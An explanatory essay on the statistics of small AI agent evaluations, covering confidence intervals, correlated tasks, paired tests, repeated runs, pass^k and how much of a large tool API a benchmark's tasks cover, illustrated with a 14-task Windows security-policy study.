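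A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible true rates. If the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The Wilson interval works well for small numbers of pass-or-fail results. With N tasks, an observed rate p and z = 1.96, its formula is:

- centre = (p + z²/2N) / (1 + z²/N)
- half-width = z / (1 + z²/N) × √(p(1 − p)/N + z²/4N²)

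If a model passes seven of 14 tasks, the interval for its pass rate runs from about 27% to 73%. This result could easily have come from a model that fails most such tasks or from one that passes most of them.

When evaluators report an interval, they more often use p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the fraction of tasks passed and N is the number of tasks. This formula relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. If a model passes all 14 tasks in a test, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found zero-width intervals on a 20-question LangChain test in which models spell out strings by calling a separate tool for each letter. Other intervals on the same test extended below 0% or above 100%.

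A score of 14 out of 14 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 19% (a one-sided 95% bound). A model with failure rate f passes 14 independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − f)¹⁴, which is about 5% when f is 19%. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 consecutive passes, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated thousands of evaluations in which they knew the true rate. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals were accurate even for small sets of questions.

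### Tasks from the same policy

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks from one policy probably aren't. They may involve the same part of Windows, and one misreading of the policy could cause errors in several of them.

The design effect measures how much information this overlap costs. If each policy has m tasks,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between results from the same policy. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a policy's tasks always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

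With 14 tasks across six policies, m averages 14/6 = 2.33. If ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1.67, and the 14 tasks give about as much information as eight independent ones. Seven passes out of 14 would then be consistent with a true rate of about 22% to 78%. Unequal groups reduce the effective number of tasks slightly, to about 7.5 if the policies had 4, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 tasks.

The value of 0.5 is a guess. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ on two other benchmarks and found very different values:

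| ρ | Situation | What 14 tasks would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated tasks | 14 |
| 0.04 | Programming tasks from the same software project | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | Assumed for the Windows policies | 8.4 |
| 0.74 | Variants of the same school maths question | 7.0 |
| 1 | A policy's tasks always pass or fail together | 6 |

The Windows tasks probably fall between the programming tasks and the maths variants, because tasks from one policy are different jobs with a shared purpose.

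In Qiu's maths test, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. The formula understated this increase by about a fifth because it doesn't account for the limited supply of templates. A version that included this limit predicted the increase almost exactly.

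It is better to draw new tasks from new policies than from policies already covered. With ρ = 0.5, another 14 tasks from the same six policies would raise the total from the equivalent of about 8.4 independent tasks to 9.9. Drawing them from six new policies would raise it to 16.8.

Larger benchmarks have the same problem. BFCL's 800 multi-turn tasks are four versions of 200 scenarios. If the versions were as alike as the maths variants, the 800 tasks would give about as much information as 250 independent ones. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the true rate. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled when the calculation allowed for groups of related questions.

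### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. This removes some of the luck in the choice of tasks, because both systems face the same easy and hard cases.

Suppose system A passes ten of the 14 tasks and system B passes six. McNemar's exact test compares them using only the tasks on which they differ, because tasks that both pass or both fail give no evidence about which is better. If the systems are equally good, each task on which they differ is equally likely to be won by either. If A passes everything B does and four more, it wins all four of these tasks, and the probability of a result at least this one-sided in either direction, the p-value, is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If A instead wins seven and loses three, its lead is still four tasks, but the p-value is 0.34. Even without a loss, A would need at least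 six wins for a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold.

The test still treats tasks from one policy as independent. A more cautious evaluator can average each system's scores within each policy and count which system wins more policies, a procedure known as a sign test. With six policies:

- six wins out of six give p = 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03
- five wins out of six give p = 2 × (1 + 6) × (1/2)⁶ = 0.22

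Six policies can therefore produce a p-value below 0.05 only if one system wins all of them.

Fernández Saura and colleagues predicted that models would do better with documentation on every policy, and report that they did. If a model improved on all six policies, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.03 for that model. But the evidence they cite is that every model's average score rose, which could happen even if scores fell on one or two policies. Testing three models doesn't provide 18 independent comparisons, because all three faced the same six policies. A table of scores by policy would have shown whether each model improved on all six.

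The sign test also ignores the size of each gain. Llama-3-70b gained 37 F1 points on average, and its gains on the two printed tasks were 86 and 20 points. Suppose the gains varied between policies with a standard deviation of 30 points. Student's t-distribution, which accounts for estimating the spread from only six values, would then give a 95% interval of 37 ± 31 points. Documentation would clearly have helped that model, but the average gain could be anywhere from 6 to 68 points. For the other two models, which gained about 15 points on average, the same calculation would give an interval that includes zero.

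### Intervals for F1

F1 can take values between 0 and 1, so the Wilson interval doesn't apply. Miller points out that the developers of Llama 3 had used the pass-or-fail formula for F1 anyway, which tends to make the interval too wide. Evaluators often use the bootstrap instead:

1. Draw 14 tasks at random from the 14, with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the average F1 of this new set.
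3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To allow for related tasks, the evaluator draws six policies instead of 14 tasks and includes all the tasks from each policy drawn.

With six policies, this bootstrap interval is usually too narrow. The resampled averages vary less than averages from new policies would, and the method does not account for the uncertainty in a spread estimated from six values. In the example with a standard deviation of 30 points, the bootstrap would give about ±22 points instead of ±31. If documentation helped on all six policies, the average effect is positive in every resample, so the interval cannot include zero. The same would be true with three policies, although the sign test would then give p = 0.25.

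Qiu measured how often such intervals fail. When 40 programming tasks were drawn from eight software projects, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 91% of the time. With four projects the figure was 82%, with two it was 53%, and with one it was zero. With six policies, it would probably be between 82% and 91%. To correct the intervals, Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on similar tasks and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought the figures back to between 93% and 98% when each score measured success in a single attempt. The Windows study has no earlier results from which to estimate ρ, so an evaluator could only show the interval for several values of ρ.

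Pooling the calls from all tasks into one F1 score also makes uncertainty harder to estimate, because the score is no longer a simple average. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, bootstrap intervals for a pooled F1 were too narrow, while Bayesian intervals were accurate. Their simulations treated items as independent, but calls within a sequence depend on one another, so their method would need adapting.

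### More runs of the same tasks

A model may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Running each task several times gives a better estimate of the model's chance of passing that task, but it provides no information about other tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of variation. With M independent tasks and N runs of each,

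variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + variance between runs / N) / M.

Adding tasks reduces the error from both variation between tasks and variation between runs of the same task, while adding runs reduces only the latter. If the chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average variance between runs of the same task is 1/6. With 14 tasks, the standard error of the average pass rate is then 13.4 percentage points with one run per task, 8.5 points with ten runs and 7.7 points with an unlimited number.

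Treating every run as a new task hides this limit. In a simulated example by Milletarì and Kundu, a model attempted 20 tasks 20 times each. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5. Two papers from 2026 avoid this mistake by resampling tasks. *SkillBuffBench* does so because results vary more between tasks than between repeats of the same task. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* has 15 tasks with five runs each. Its intervals are typically about 1.5 times as wide as intervals based on individual runs, and it presents even these as approximate descriptions of the 15 tasks.

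If the evaluator cares only about a fixed set of tasks, variation between tasks does not matter, and enough runs can make the score as precise as needed. For example, a company that wants to know whether an update has damaged 14 procedures it uses every day needs to test only those 14, provided it runs each one enough times.

Differences between runs can still be large on a medium-sized benchmark. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports running an unchanged agent twice on τ²-bench's retail tasks, three days apart. The average score did not change, but the 95% interval for the difference was −7 to +7 points, so the paper treats differences of a few points on those tasks as run-to-run variation.

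Miller advises against reducing this variation by setting the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. A model that would pass one task 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may then always pass the first and always fail the second. Repeated runs of the same task agree, but scores differ more between tasks, and the evaluation no longer tests the model as people will use it.

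### The chance of succeeding every time

A customer-service agent that handles the same request thousands of times needs to be consistent. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for this, the probability that a model succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With six successes in eight runs, pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain no failure, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%.

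Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but this shortcut overestimates on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. The 21% estimate is also very uncertain. If the true chance of success were 75%, the variance formula in Milletarì and Kundu gives a standard error of 29 percentage points for this one task.

The evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, because models with the same average score can differ in pass^k. If a model always passes one of two tasks and never passes the other, its average score and its pass^4 are both 50%. If it passes each task half the time, its average score is still 50%, but its pass^4 is about 6%.

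Pass^k is useful for finding where failures occur. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. Yao and colleagues correctly present the drop as evidence of inconsistency. GPT-4o must also have been quite dependable on some tasks and much worse on others, because a model with a 61% chance of success on every task would have a pass^8 of only 2%.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) shows how results vary between runs by sorting tasks into those the agent solved in every run, in some runs and in none. With 14 tasks, an evaluator could report the number of successful runs for each.

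### How many tasks a comparison needs

To plan a comparison, the evaluator chooses the smallest difference worth detecting and how often the test should detect it. The usual choice is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of reporting one where none exists. If the two systems attempt different tasks, once each, the number of tasks per system is roughly

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

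| True success rates | Difference | Tasks per system |
|---|---|---|
| 77.5% and 82.5% | 5 points | about 1,000 |
| 75% and 85% | 10 points | about 250 |
| 70% and 90% | 20 points | about 60 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. The formula is unreliable with only 14 tasks per system, but it suggests that the smallest detectable difference is nearly 50 percentage points, such as 27% against 73%.

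Giving both systems the same tasks can reduce the number of tasks needed to compare them, depending on how often their results differ. Detecting a five-point difference between systems that score near 80% takes about 460 tasks if their results differ on 15% of them. If the two systems' results are unrelated, using the same tasks doesn't reduce the number needed.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example in which 969 are needed to detect a three-point difference. The example mistakenly puts the variance of the difference at 1/9. Miller's formula gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730. The example also assumes no variation between runs, which may be reasonable for multiple-choice questions but not for agents. Adding the run-to-run variance from Miller's other examples raises the requirement to about 3,600 tasks with one run each. A thousand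 is a sensible order of magnitude, but the right number depends on the size of the difference to be detected and on how much the runs vary.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that evaluations should report uncertainty but object to Miller's reliance on the central limit theorem for small benchmarks. In their simulations of grouped questions, Miller's correction also gave intervals that were too narrow when there was little data. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was accurate. The simulations somewhat favoured the Bayesian methods because they generated data from the assumptions those methods use. When the researchers changed the assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The researchers do not give a minimum number of questions, because the methods they recommend are easy to use with any number.

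In a later paper, *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) find that more tasks are not always the best use of money. They studied nine agent benchmarks, including τ-bench's airline tasks, and measured how well each benchmark's ranking of models would hold up with new tasks and with different scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. On their scale from 0 to 1, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would improve a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.10, because each benchmark covered only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. They estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark, about 126 in total, would give a reliability of 0.71 at a sixth of the full cost.

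That result supports small samples from many varied sources, but the 14 tasks here come from only six Windows policies. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) supports small sets in a different way, by estimating a model's score on a large knowledge test to within 2 points on average from 100 chosen questions, less than 1% of the total. The method relies on finding questions whose results predict results on many others, which requires first running models on the full test. There is no larger set of Windows tasks from which to choose 14 representative ones.

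### What 14 careful tasks are good for

A small set of tasks is useful for finding out how a system fails. A single run in which a model deletes the wrong registry value proves that the model can make that mistake. If a type of failure affects 20% of tasks, 14 independent tasks have a 96% chance of including at least one example. The chance falls to 51% for a failure that affects 5% of tasks and to 13% for one that affects 1%. Not seeing a rare but serious error in 14 tasks is therefore weak evidence that it won't happen.

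Yao and colleagues make a similar argument for τ-bench, preferring a small number of high-quality tasks and many runs of each. Their 115 retail tasks were enough to show that GPT-4o was inconsistent, because the drop from 61% to 25% was so large, but would have been too few to rank two agents a few points apart. Princeton's cleaned set of 26 airline tasks is also too small to rank agents with close scores. The three best agents score 83.1%, 80.8% and 78.5%, and the gap between first and third is barely more than one task.

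Even 14 tasks can reveal a very large effect. If a model passed one task without documentation, and passed that task and 12 others with it, McNemar's test would give p = 0.0005. Allowing for related tasks would weaken this evidence, but a gain on all six policies would still be hard to attribute to luck. More tasks would have reduced the effect of luck in the Windows study, but they would not have removed the advantage that its choice of documentation gave, or any errors in the answer key.

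A small set also lets experts test the evaluation method before anyone pays for a thousand tasks. They can read every run, find correct answers that the scoring program rejects, and fix the program. The runs also give an initial estimate of how much results vary between attempts. They are less useful for estimating how similar tasks from the same policy are. Qiu recommends estimating this with a pilot that has several problems from each of at least 15 sources, so six policies would be too few even for a pilot of a larger Windows benchmark.

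## How much of the API the tasks reach

Coverage, the share of the API that the tasks use, has to be measured separately from a model's score. The catalogue in the Windows study has 2,637 functions, and a model could get full marks on all 14 tasks without knowing what most of the functions do. A confidence interval on the score doesn't measure coverage either, because it describes how the model would do on more tasks of the same kind.

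### Four kinds of coverage

Software testers already have measures for this. For REST APIs, a common type of web service, Martín López, Segura Rueda and Ruiz Cortés (2019), in *Test coverage criteria for RESTful web APIs*, defined ten. On two services with real bugs, tests with higher coverage also tended to run more of the code and find more faults. Four measures are especially useful for tool calls:

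- **Function coverage** is the share of the catalogue's functions that occur in at least one task.
- **Parameter coverage** is the share of parameters that at least one task uses. If a parameter has a fixed set of choices, such as `Buy` and `Sell`, evaluators can also count the share of values.
- **Pair coverage** is the share of all ordered pairs of functions that occur one directly after the other in some task.
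- **Error coverage** is the share of documented error responses that occur during the tests.

*Restats* (Corradini, Zampieri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a pet shop's API with seven operations. Of the test suite's five requests, two list the pets, two add a pet, and one uses an operation that doesn't exist. The tests therefore cover two of the seven operations, or 29%, and never search for, update or delete a pet.

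A function counts as covered after a single call. *AgentAssay* (2026), which applies function coverage to agents, notes that one trivial input counts for as much as a wide range of inputs. Its version of the metric counts the functions that the agent called, not those in an answer key, so an agent can raise its coverage by calling functions it doesn't need.

Error cases tend to get less testing than normal use. In *REST API Testing in DevOps* (2024), automatic testing tools reached nearly all of a healthcare system's operations and parameters but not all of its documented response codes. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined points in agent software where the next step depends on the language model's output. Existing tests fully covered 38% of these points in the code for tool actions and 18% in the code for error recovery.

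A policy also forbids some calls. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) includes the tools an agent must not use among the things tests should cover. An evaluator could similarly count how many of a policy's prohibitions at least one task tests.

### Coverage in the Windows study

The two printed answer keys have no functions in common, so their coverage is easy to work out:

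| Measure | In the two printed keys | In the catalogue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 8 | 2,637 | 0.3% |
| Parameters | 0 | unknown | 0% |
| Ordered pairs | 6 | about 6.95 million | 0.00009% |
| Error responses | 0 | unknown | 0% |

The number of pairs is 2,637 squared, including pairs in which a function follows itself. Error coverage is zero because the study compared function names without running the calls.

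The other 12 keys are unpublished. If each of the 14 tasks used five functions that no other task used, together they would cover 70 functions, or 2.7% of the catalogue, and 56 ordered pairs, or 0.0008% of those possible. The real figures may well be lower, because tasks from the same policy are likely to share functions.

Fernández Saura and colleagues checked that the documentation contained every function in the answer key, and they present this as a test of completeness. The check could not reveal functions that no task used, so even a study with a single one-call task could pass it.

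The low percentages are partly due to the size of the catalogue. It covers system management and networking as well as security, and many of its functions may never be useful for countering an attack. It would be fairer to divide by the number of functions that security policies need, but nobody has counted them.

Most of the 6.95 million pairs are also meaningless as steps in a task. *Empirical Comparison of Black-box Test Case Generation Tools for RESTful APIs* (2021), by the team behind Restats, leaves sequences out of its measurements for this reason. API specifications do not record which sequences make sense, and there is no standard definition of a meaningful sequence. RestTestGen, one of the tools it compares, links two operations if the output of one can serve as input to the other, which it infers from the names and types of their parameters. An evaluator could count only those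 linked pairs instead, though this would miss rules such as deleting a registry value before closing its section.

### Covering combinations with fewer tasks

Suppose a booking function has two trip types, three cabins and four payment methods. Testing every combination takes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 tasks. *REST API Fuzzing by Coverage Level Guided Blackbox Testing* (2021) uses the same numbers to explain that 12 tests are enough to include every pair of values from different parameters. This is pairwise testing, the simplest form of t-way combinatorial testing, in which the tests include every combination of values for every set of t parameters.

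The case for testing combinations of parameters rests on research by NIST, the US standards institute, between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters caused most software failures, and nearly all involved no more than six. In several studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing had found.

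Language models may not follow this pattern. A model can fail because of an unusual phrase or a long conversation, neither of which is a parameter of the function. Evaluators could treat such features as extra factors, for example by testing each payment method in both a short and a long conversation. They would still need evidence that combinations of two or three factors account for most of a model's mistakes.

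The same approach works for the order of events. NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* gives an example with six events, which can occur in 720 orders. Ten tests are enough to cover every order of any three events, with other events allowed in between. Two tests, one sequence and its reverse, are enough to cover both orders of any two events.

By that definition, two unrealistic tasks, one calling all 2,637 Windows functions in a row and the other calling them in reverse, would cover every ordered pair of different functions. NIST's method is meant for software that has to handle any order, whereas a model has to choose a sensible one. The method would suit a test in which a customer makes six independent requests, because ten versions of the conversation could show whether their order affects the model's success.

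### Estimating what the tasks have missed

If the tasks are a random sample, the evaluator can estimate how often new tasks will need functions that the sample lacks. The Good–Turing method, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers, bases this estimate on the items that occur only once. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing, where the chance that the next input does something new is roughly

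number of behaviours seen exactly once / number of inputs tried.

In one example, a program tried 63.6 million inputs on an image library in 12 hours, and 447 paths through the code occurred exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about seven in a million.

Suppose an evaluator draws 50 tasks at random from a company's records. Their keys contain 200 calls to 60 different functions, and 30 of those functions occur only once. The estimate is then 30/200, so about 15% of the calls in future tasks will be to functions missing from the sample. Calls within a task are related, so it is safer to count by task. Each new task should add about 30/50, or 0.6, new functions.

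If the company's catalogue were as large as the Windows one, these 60 functions would make up 2.3% of it but account for about 85% of the calls that people need. A set of tasks can therefore cover actual use well even if it reaches only a small share of the functions.

The two printed Windows keys are too small a sample for this method. Each of the eight functions occurs only once, so the method would estimate that every call in the next task is to a new function. The full set of keys would give a better estimate, but only for the kind of policy the researchers sampled. The estimates in *STADS* are limited in the same way, since they hold only for inputs that the testing program can generate. If experts make up the tasks themselves, the method at best estimates what else those experts would think of.

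### Even coverage or real use

An evaluator can give every function the same number of tasks or sample tasks in proportion to real use. The two methods may produce very different scores. Suppose an API has 100 functions and five of them account for 80% of all calls. A model gets 95% of calls right on those five and 60% on the rest. It would score about 88% on a sample of real calls and about 62% on a test that covers all 100 functions equally.

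The 88% is the better prediction of what users will experience, but the even test is better for finding functions the model cannot use. A function that makes up one call in 1,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100 calls, even if it does something as serious as deleting a customer's account.

If the evaluator knows how often people use each function, a test that covers functions evenly can also estimate how well the model performs for users, by weighting each function's result by its share of calls. Otherwise, a sensible compromise is to sample tasks from real use and add tasks for every function that could cause serious harm.

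Labels could help identify those functions. Tools offered by Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can carry labels that mark them as read-only or destructive. However, in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found that 59% of 2,766 tools from randomly chosen MCP servers had no safety labels. Someone would have to check the unlabeled tools by hand.

### How many functions the model has to choose from

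A benchmark can have a large catalogue without making the model search it. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has 220 tools, but the model sees an average of only 15 per task and needs about four of them. There are 1,365 ways to choose four tools from 15, compared with about 95 million from 220. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) also gives the model a short list for each task, made up of the correct tools and some distractors. Since the correct tools are always on the list, a good score does not show that a model could find them in the full catalogue.

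The shortlist of function descriptions in the Windows study also always included every function in the answer key, because Fernández Saura and colleagues used the key to set the list's length for each task. To include them all, the list had to have 17 descriptions for the task about running programs and 54 for the registry task.

A system in real use has no answer key, so it has to choose the number of descriptions in some other way. If it used 17 for both tasks, the registry task would be missing the description of at least one of its five functions. If it used 54, the task about running programs would include 51 descriptions that are not in the key, compared with 14 in the study. The reported gain of 22 percentage points from documentation is therefore a best case for retrieval.

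A fairer test would set the shortlist's length using separate practice tasks. It would also report how often the shortlist contained every function in the answer key, and how the scores changed with longer and shorter lists.

The study also has no result for how well models do with a real search, which is what matters most to someone who wants to use such a system. On Sierra's banking tasks, replacing the search with exactly the right documents raised the best model's success rate by about 15 percentage points. Models also did better when they could explore the documents freely, for example through a command line, than when they had only a similarity search like the one in the Windows study.

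### How selection narrows what a score describes

The Windows scores leave out the four of the ten policies drawn that required human action. A security team would face policies with and without that requirement, and its system would have to recognise when to hand over to a person.

Suppose a system handles 80% of the software-only policies correctly. With four out of ten policies needing a person, its success rate over all policies would be 88% if it also recognised every policy that needs a person, and 48% if it wrote calls for those policies anyway. The share of policies that need a person is uncertain, because a count of four out of ten is consistent with a true share from about 17% to 69%.

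Researchers who study MCP servers usually pick well-known ones or repair the ones that don't work. To measure the effect of this selection, Afsar drew 400 servers at random from a public registry and tried to start each one once, without repairs or passwords. Of these, 48.8% started, compared with 66.7% of a hand-picked set.

The hand-picked set had only 24 servers, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 82%, and chance could explain the gap. The result for the random draw is more reliable, although some of the failures may have been temporary. Of the 400 servers, 150 failed to start for reasons other than missing passwords or unavailable packages. A benchmark that includes only working servers doesn't test how a model responds when a server fails to start.

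### Large collections and the share they test

Large catalogues have existed since at least 2023, when ToolLLM, which Vaghasiya and colleagues list among the early benchmarks, had more than 16,000 APIs. Among recent collections, MCP-Zero has 2,797 tools and MCP-Flow has 11,536, according to *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026). That paper's own collection has 1,328,233 tool descriptions taken from source code, but its purpose is to map what tools exist, not to test models on them.

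Some of these totals may count the same tool many times. Afsar found 8,726 tool records in BFCL V4's files, excluding the multi-turn tasks, but 6,002 of them repeated the name and description of another record, leaving 2,724 distinct tools. Removing duplicates reduced UltraTool, another benchmark, from 14,084 records to 2,032. Several tasks can use the same function, so the number of records is a poor measure of variety.

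The number of tasks limits how much of a catalogue a benchmark can test. The last column of this table is the number of tools divided by the number of tasks, which is how many tools each task would have to use on average, with no overlap between tasks, for the benchmark to cover the whole catalogue. Most of the figures for MCP benchmarks come from Bandi and colleagues, who compare their own benchmark with Toolathlon, MCP-Bench and others. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a computer-use benchmark, reports its own figures.

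| Benchmark | Tools or functions | Tasks | New tools needed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows study | 2,637 | 14 | 188 |
| Toolathlon | 604 | 108 | 5.6 |
| LiveMCPBench | 527 | 95 | 5.5 |
| MCP-Bench | 250 | 104 | 2.4 |
| OSWorld-MCP | 158 | 361 | 0.4 |
| MCP-Atlas | 220 | 1,000 | 0.2 |

The tasks in LiveMCPBench and Toolathlon could reach every tool only if they were long and had few tools in common. MCP-Atlas has more than enough tasks to reach all its tools, but a few popular tools could still account for most of the calls.

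The comparison by Bandi and colleagues does not include the share of tools that the tasks use. OSWorld-MCP reports that five models called 131 of its 158 tools (83%) at least once. This includes any calls the models made by mistake, so the share of tools that the tasks require may be lower. Other benchmarks could easily publish the same figure. Outsiders could work it out for the 500 public tasks in MCP-Atlas, because their reference sequences are available.

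### StateGen: generating tasks from the API

Covering a large API by hand would take a great deal of expert time. Huang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Sequential API Call Through Automated Test Generation*, let a program choose the calls first and then write a request to fit them. Their system, StateGen, works as follows:

1. A person describes what each function requires and what it changes.
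2. The program builds a sequence one call at a time, considering only calls that are valid at that point. It gives priority to calls that form a new pair with an earlier call whose result they depend on. If there are none, it favours rare pairs.
3. It may add a branch, so that different calls run depending on a condition.
4. One language model turns the program into a request in plain English, and another checks that the request is clear and natural.
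5. StateGen runs the program and records the results as the answer key.

The researchers generated 60 programs for each of three settings: a web service that stores user sessions, the machine-learning library PyTorch, and a set of speech tools from ElevenLabs. Three of them reviewed all 180 programs and requests and rejected 27 (15%) for problems such as ambiguous wording. They then drew 40 from each setting to make a benchmark of 120 tasks.

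StateGen covered more pairs with fewer programs than a version without the preference for new pairs. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to write programs directly from the documentation, its programs covered far fewer pairs, and many needed repairs before they would run. Asking a language model for varied tasks therefore seems to work poorly.

GPT-4.1, the best of the five models tested, completed 56% of the tasks. It completed 78% of the PyTorch tasks but less than half that share of the session tasks. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen many more examples of PyTorch in training. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the gap between settings shows how much a result can depend on the choice of API.

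Good coverage was possible because the APIs were tiny. The three settings have 17 functions in total and 97 possible ordered pairs. A sequence of five calls contains four neighbouring pairs, so 25 sequences could in principle cover all 97. The Windows catalogue would need about 1.7 million sequences. Someone would also have to describe its 2,637 functions by hand for the first step, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge is laborious.

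The method also avoids the hardest part of the Windows tasks, which is interpreting a policy, because its requests describe a particular program closely enough for a model to reproduce it. The sequences were chosen automatically for variety, so they may not do anything useful. The benchmark is therefore a good test of whether a model can combine functions correctly, but weak evidence of how it would handle a security team's work.

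### Wider coverage or better keys

If each task covered five new functions, covering the Windows catalogue would take 528 tasks. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed 10.8 minutes per task to judge a run, so reviewing a run of all 528 would take about 95 hours. Writing the answer keys would take much longer, and most evaluators would be tempted to save time on each one.

Using more tasks with less reliable keys can make the score less accurate. Suppose a model's true success rate is 80%, and the evaluator can build either 50 tasks with perfect keys or 500 tasks with keys that fail 15% of correct runs. The small set gives 80% on average, with a standard error of about six points. The large set gives 68% on average, with a standard error of about two points. The large set's score is more precise, but it will nearly always be further from the true rate.

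A benchmark can have wide coverage and still score tasks well. MCP-Atlas has fewer tools than LiveMCPBench but ten times as many tasks, and Vaghasiya and colleagues found in their audit that wrong verdicts were less than half as common in MCP-Atlas. The comparison is rough because the benchmarks use different scoring methods, but MCP-Atlas also went through more checking than most benchmarks. Experts ran a reference sequence for every task, other experts reviewed it, and people later audited a random sample.

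An evaluator who cannot do that much checking can use two sets of tasks. A broad set would have one explicit request for each function, such as "delete the value named Updater from this section of the registry". These keys are quick to write and leave little room for interpretation. A smaller set would come from real policies, with keys written independently by experts, and would provide the main score. When a model fails a task in the broad set, an expert can check the key and, if the failure is real, look for a policy that needs that function.
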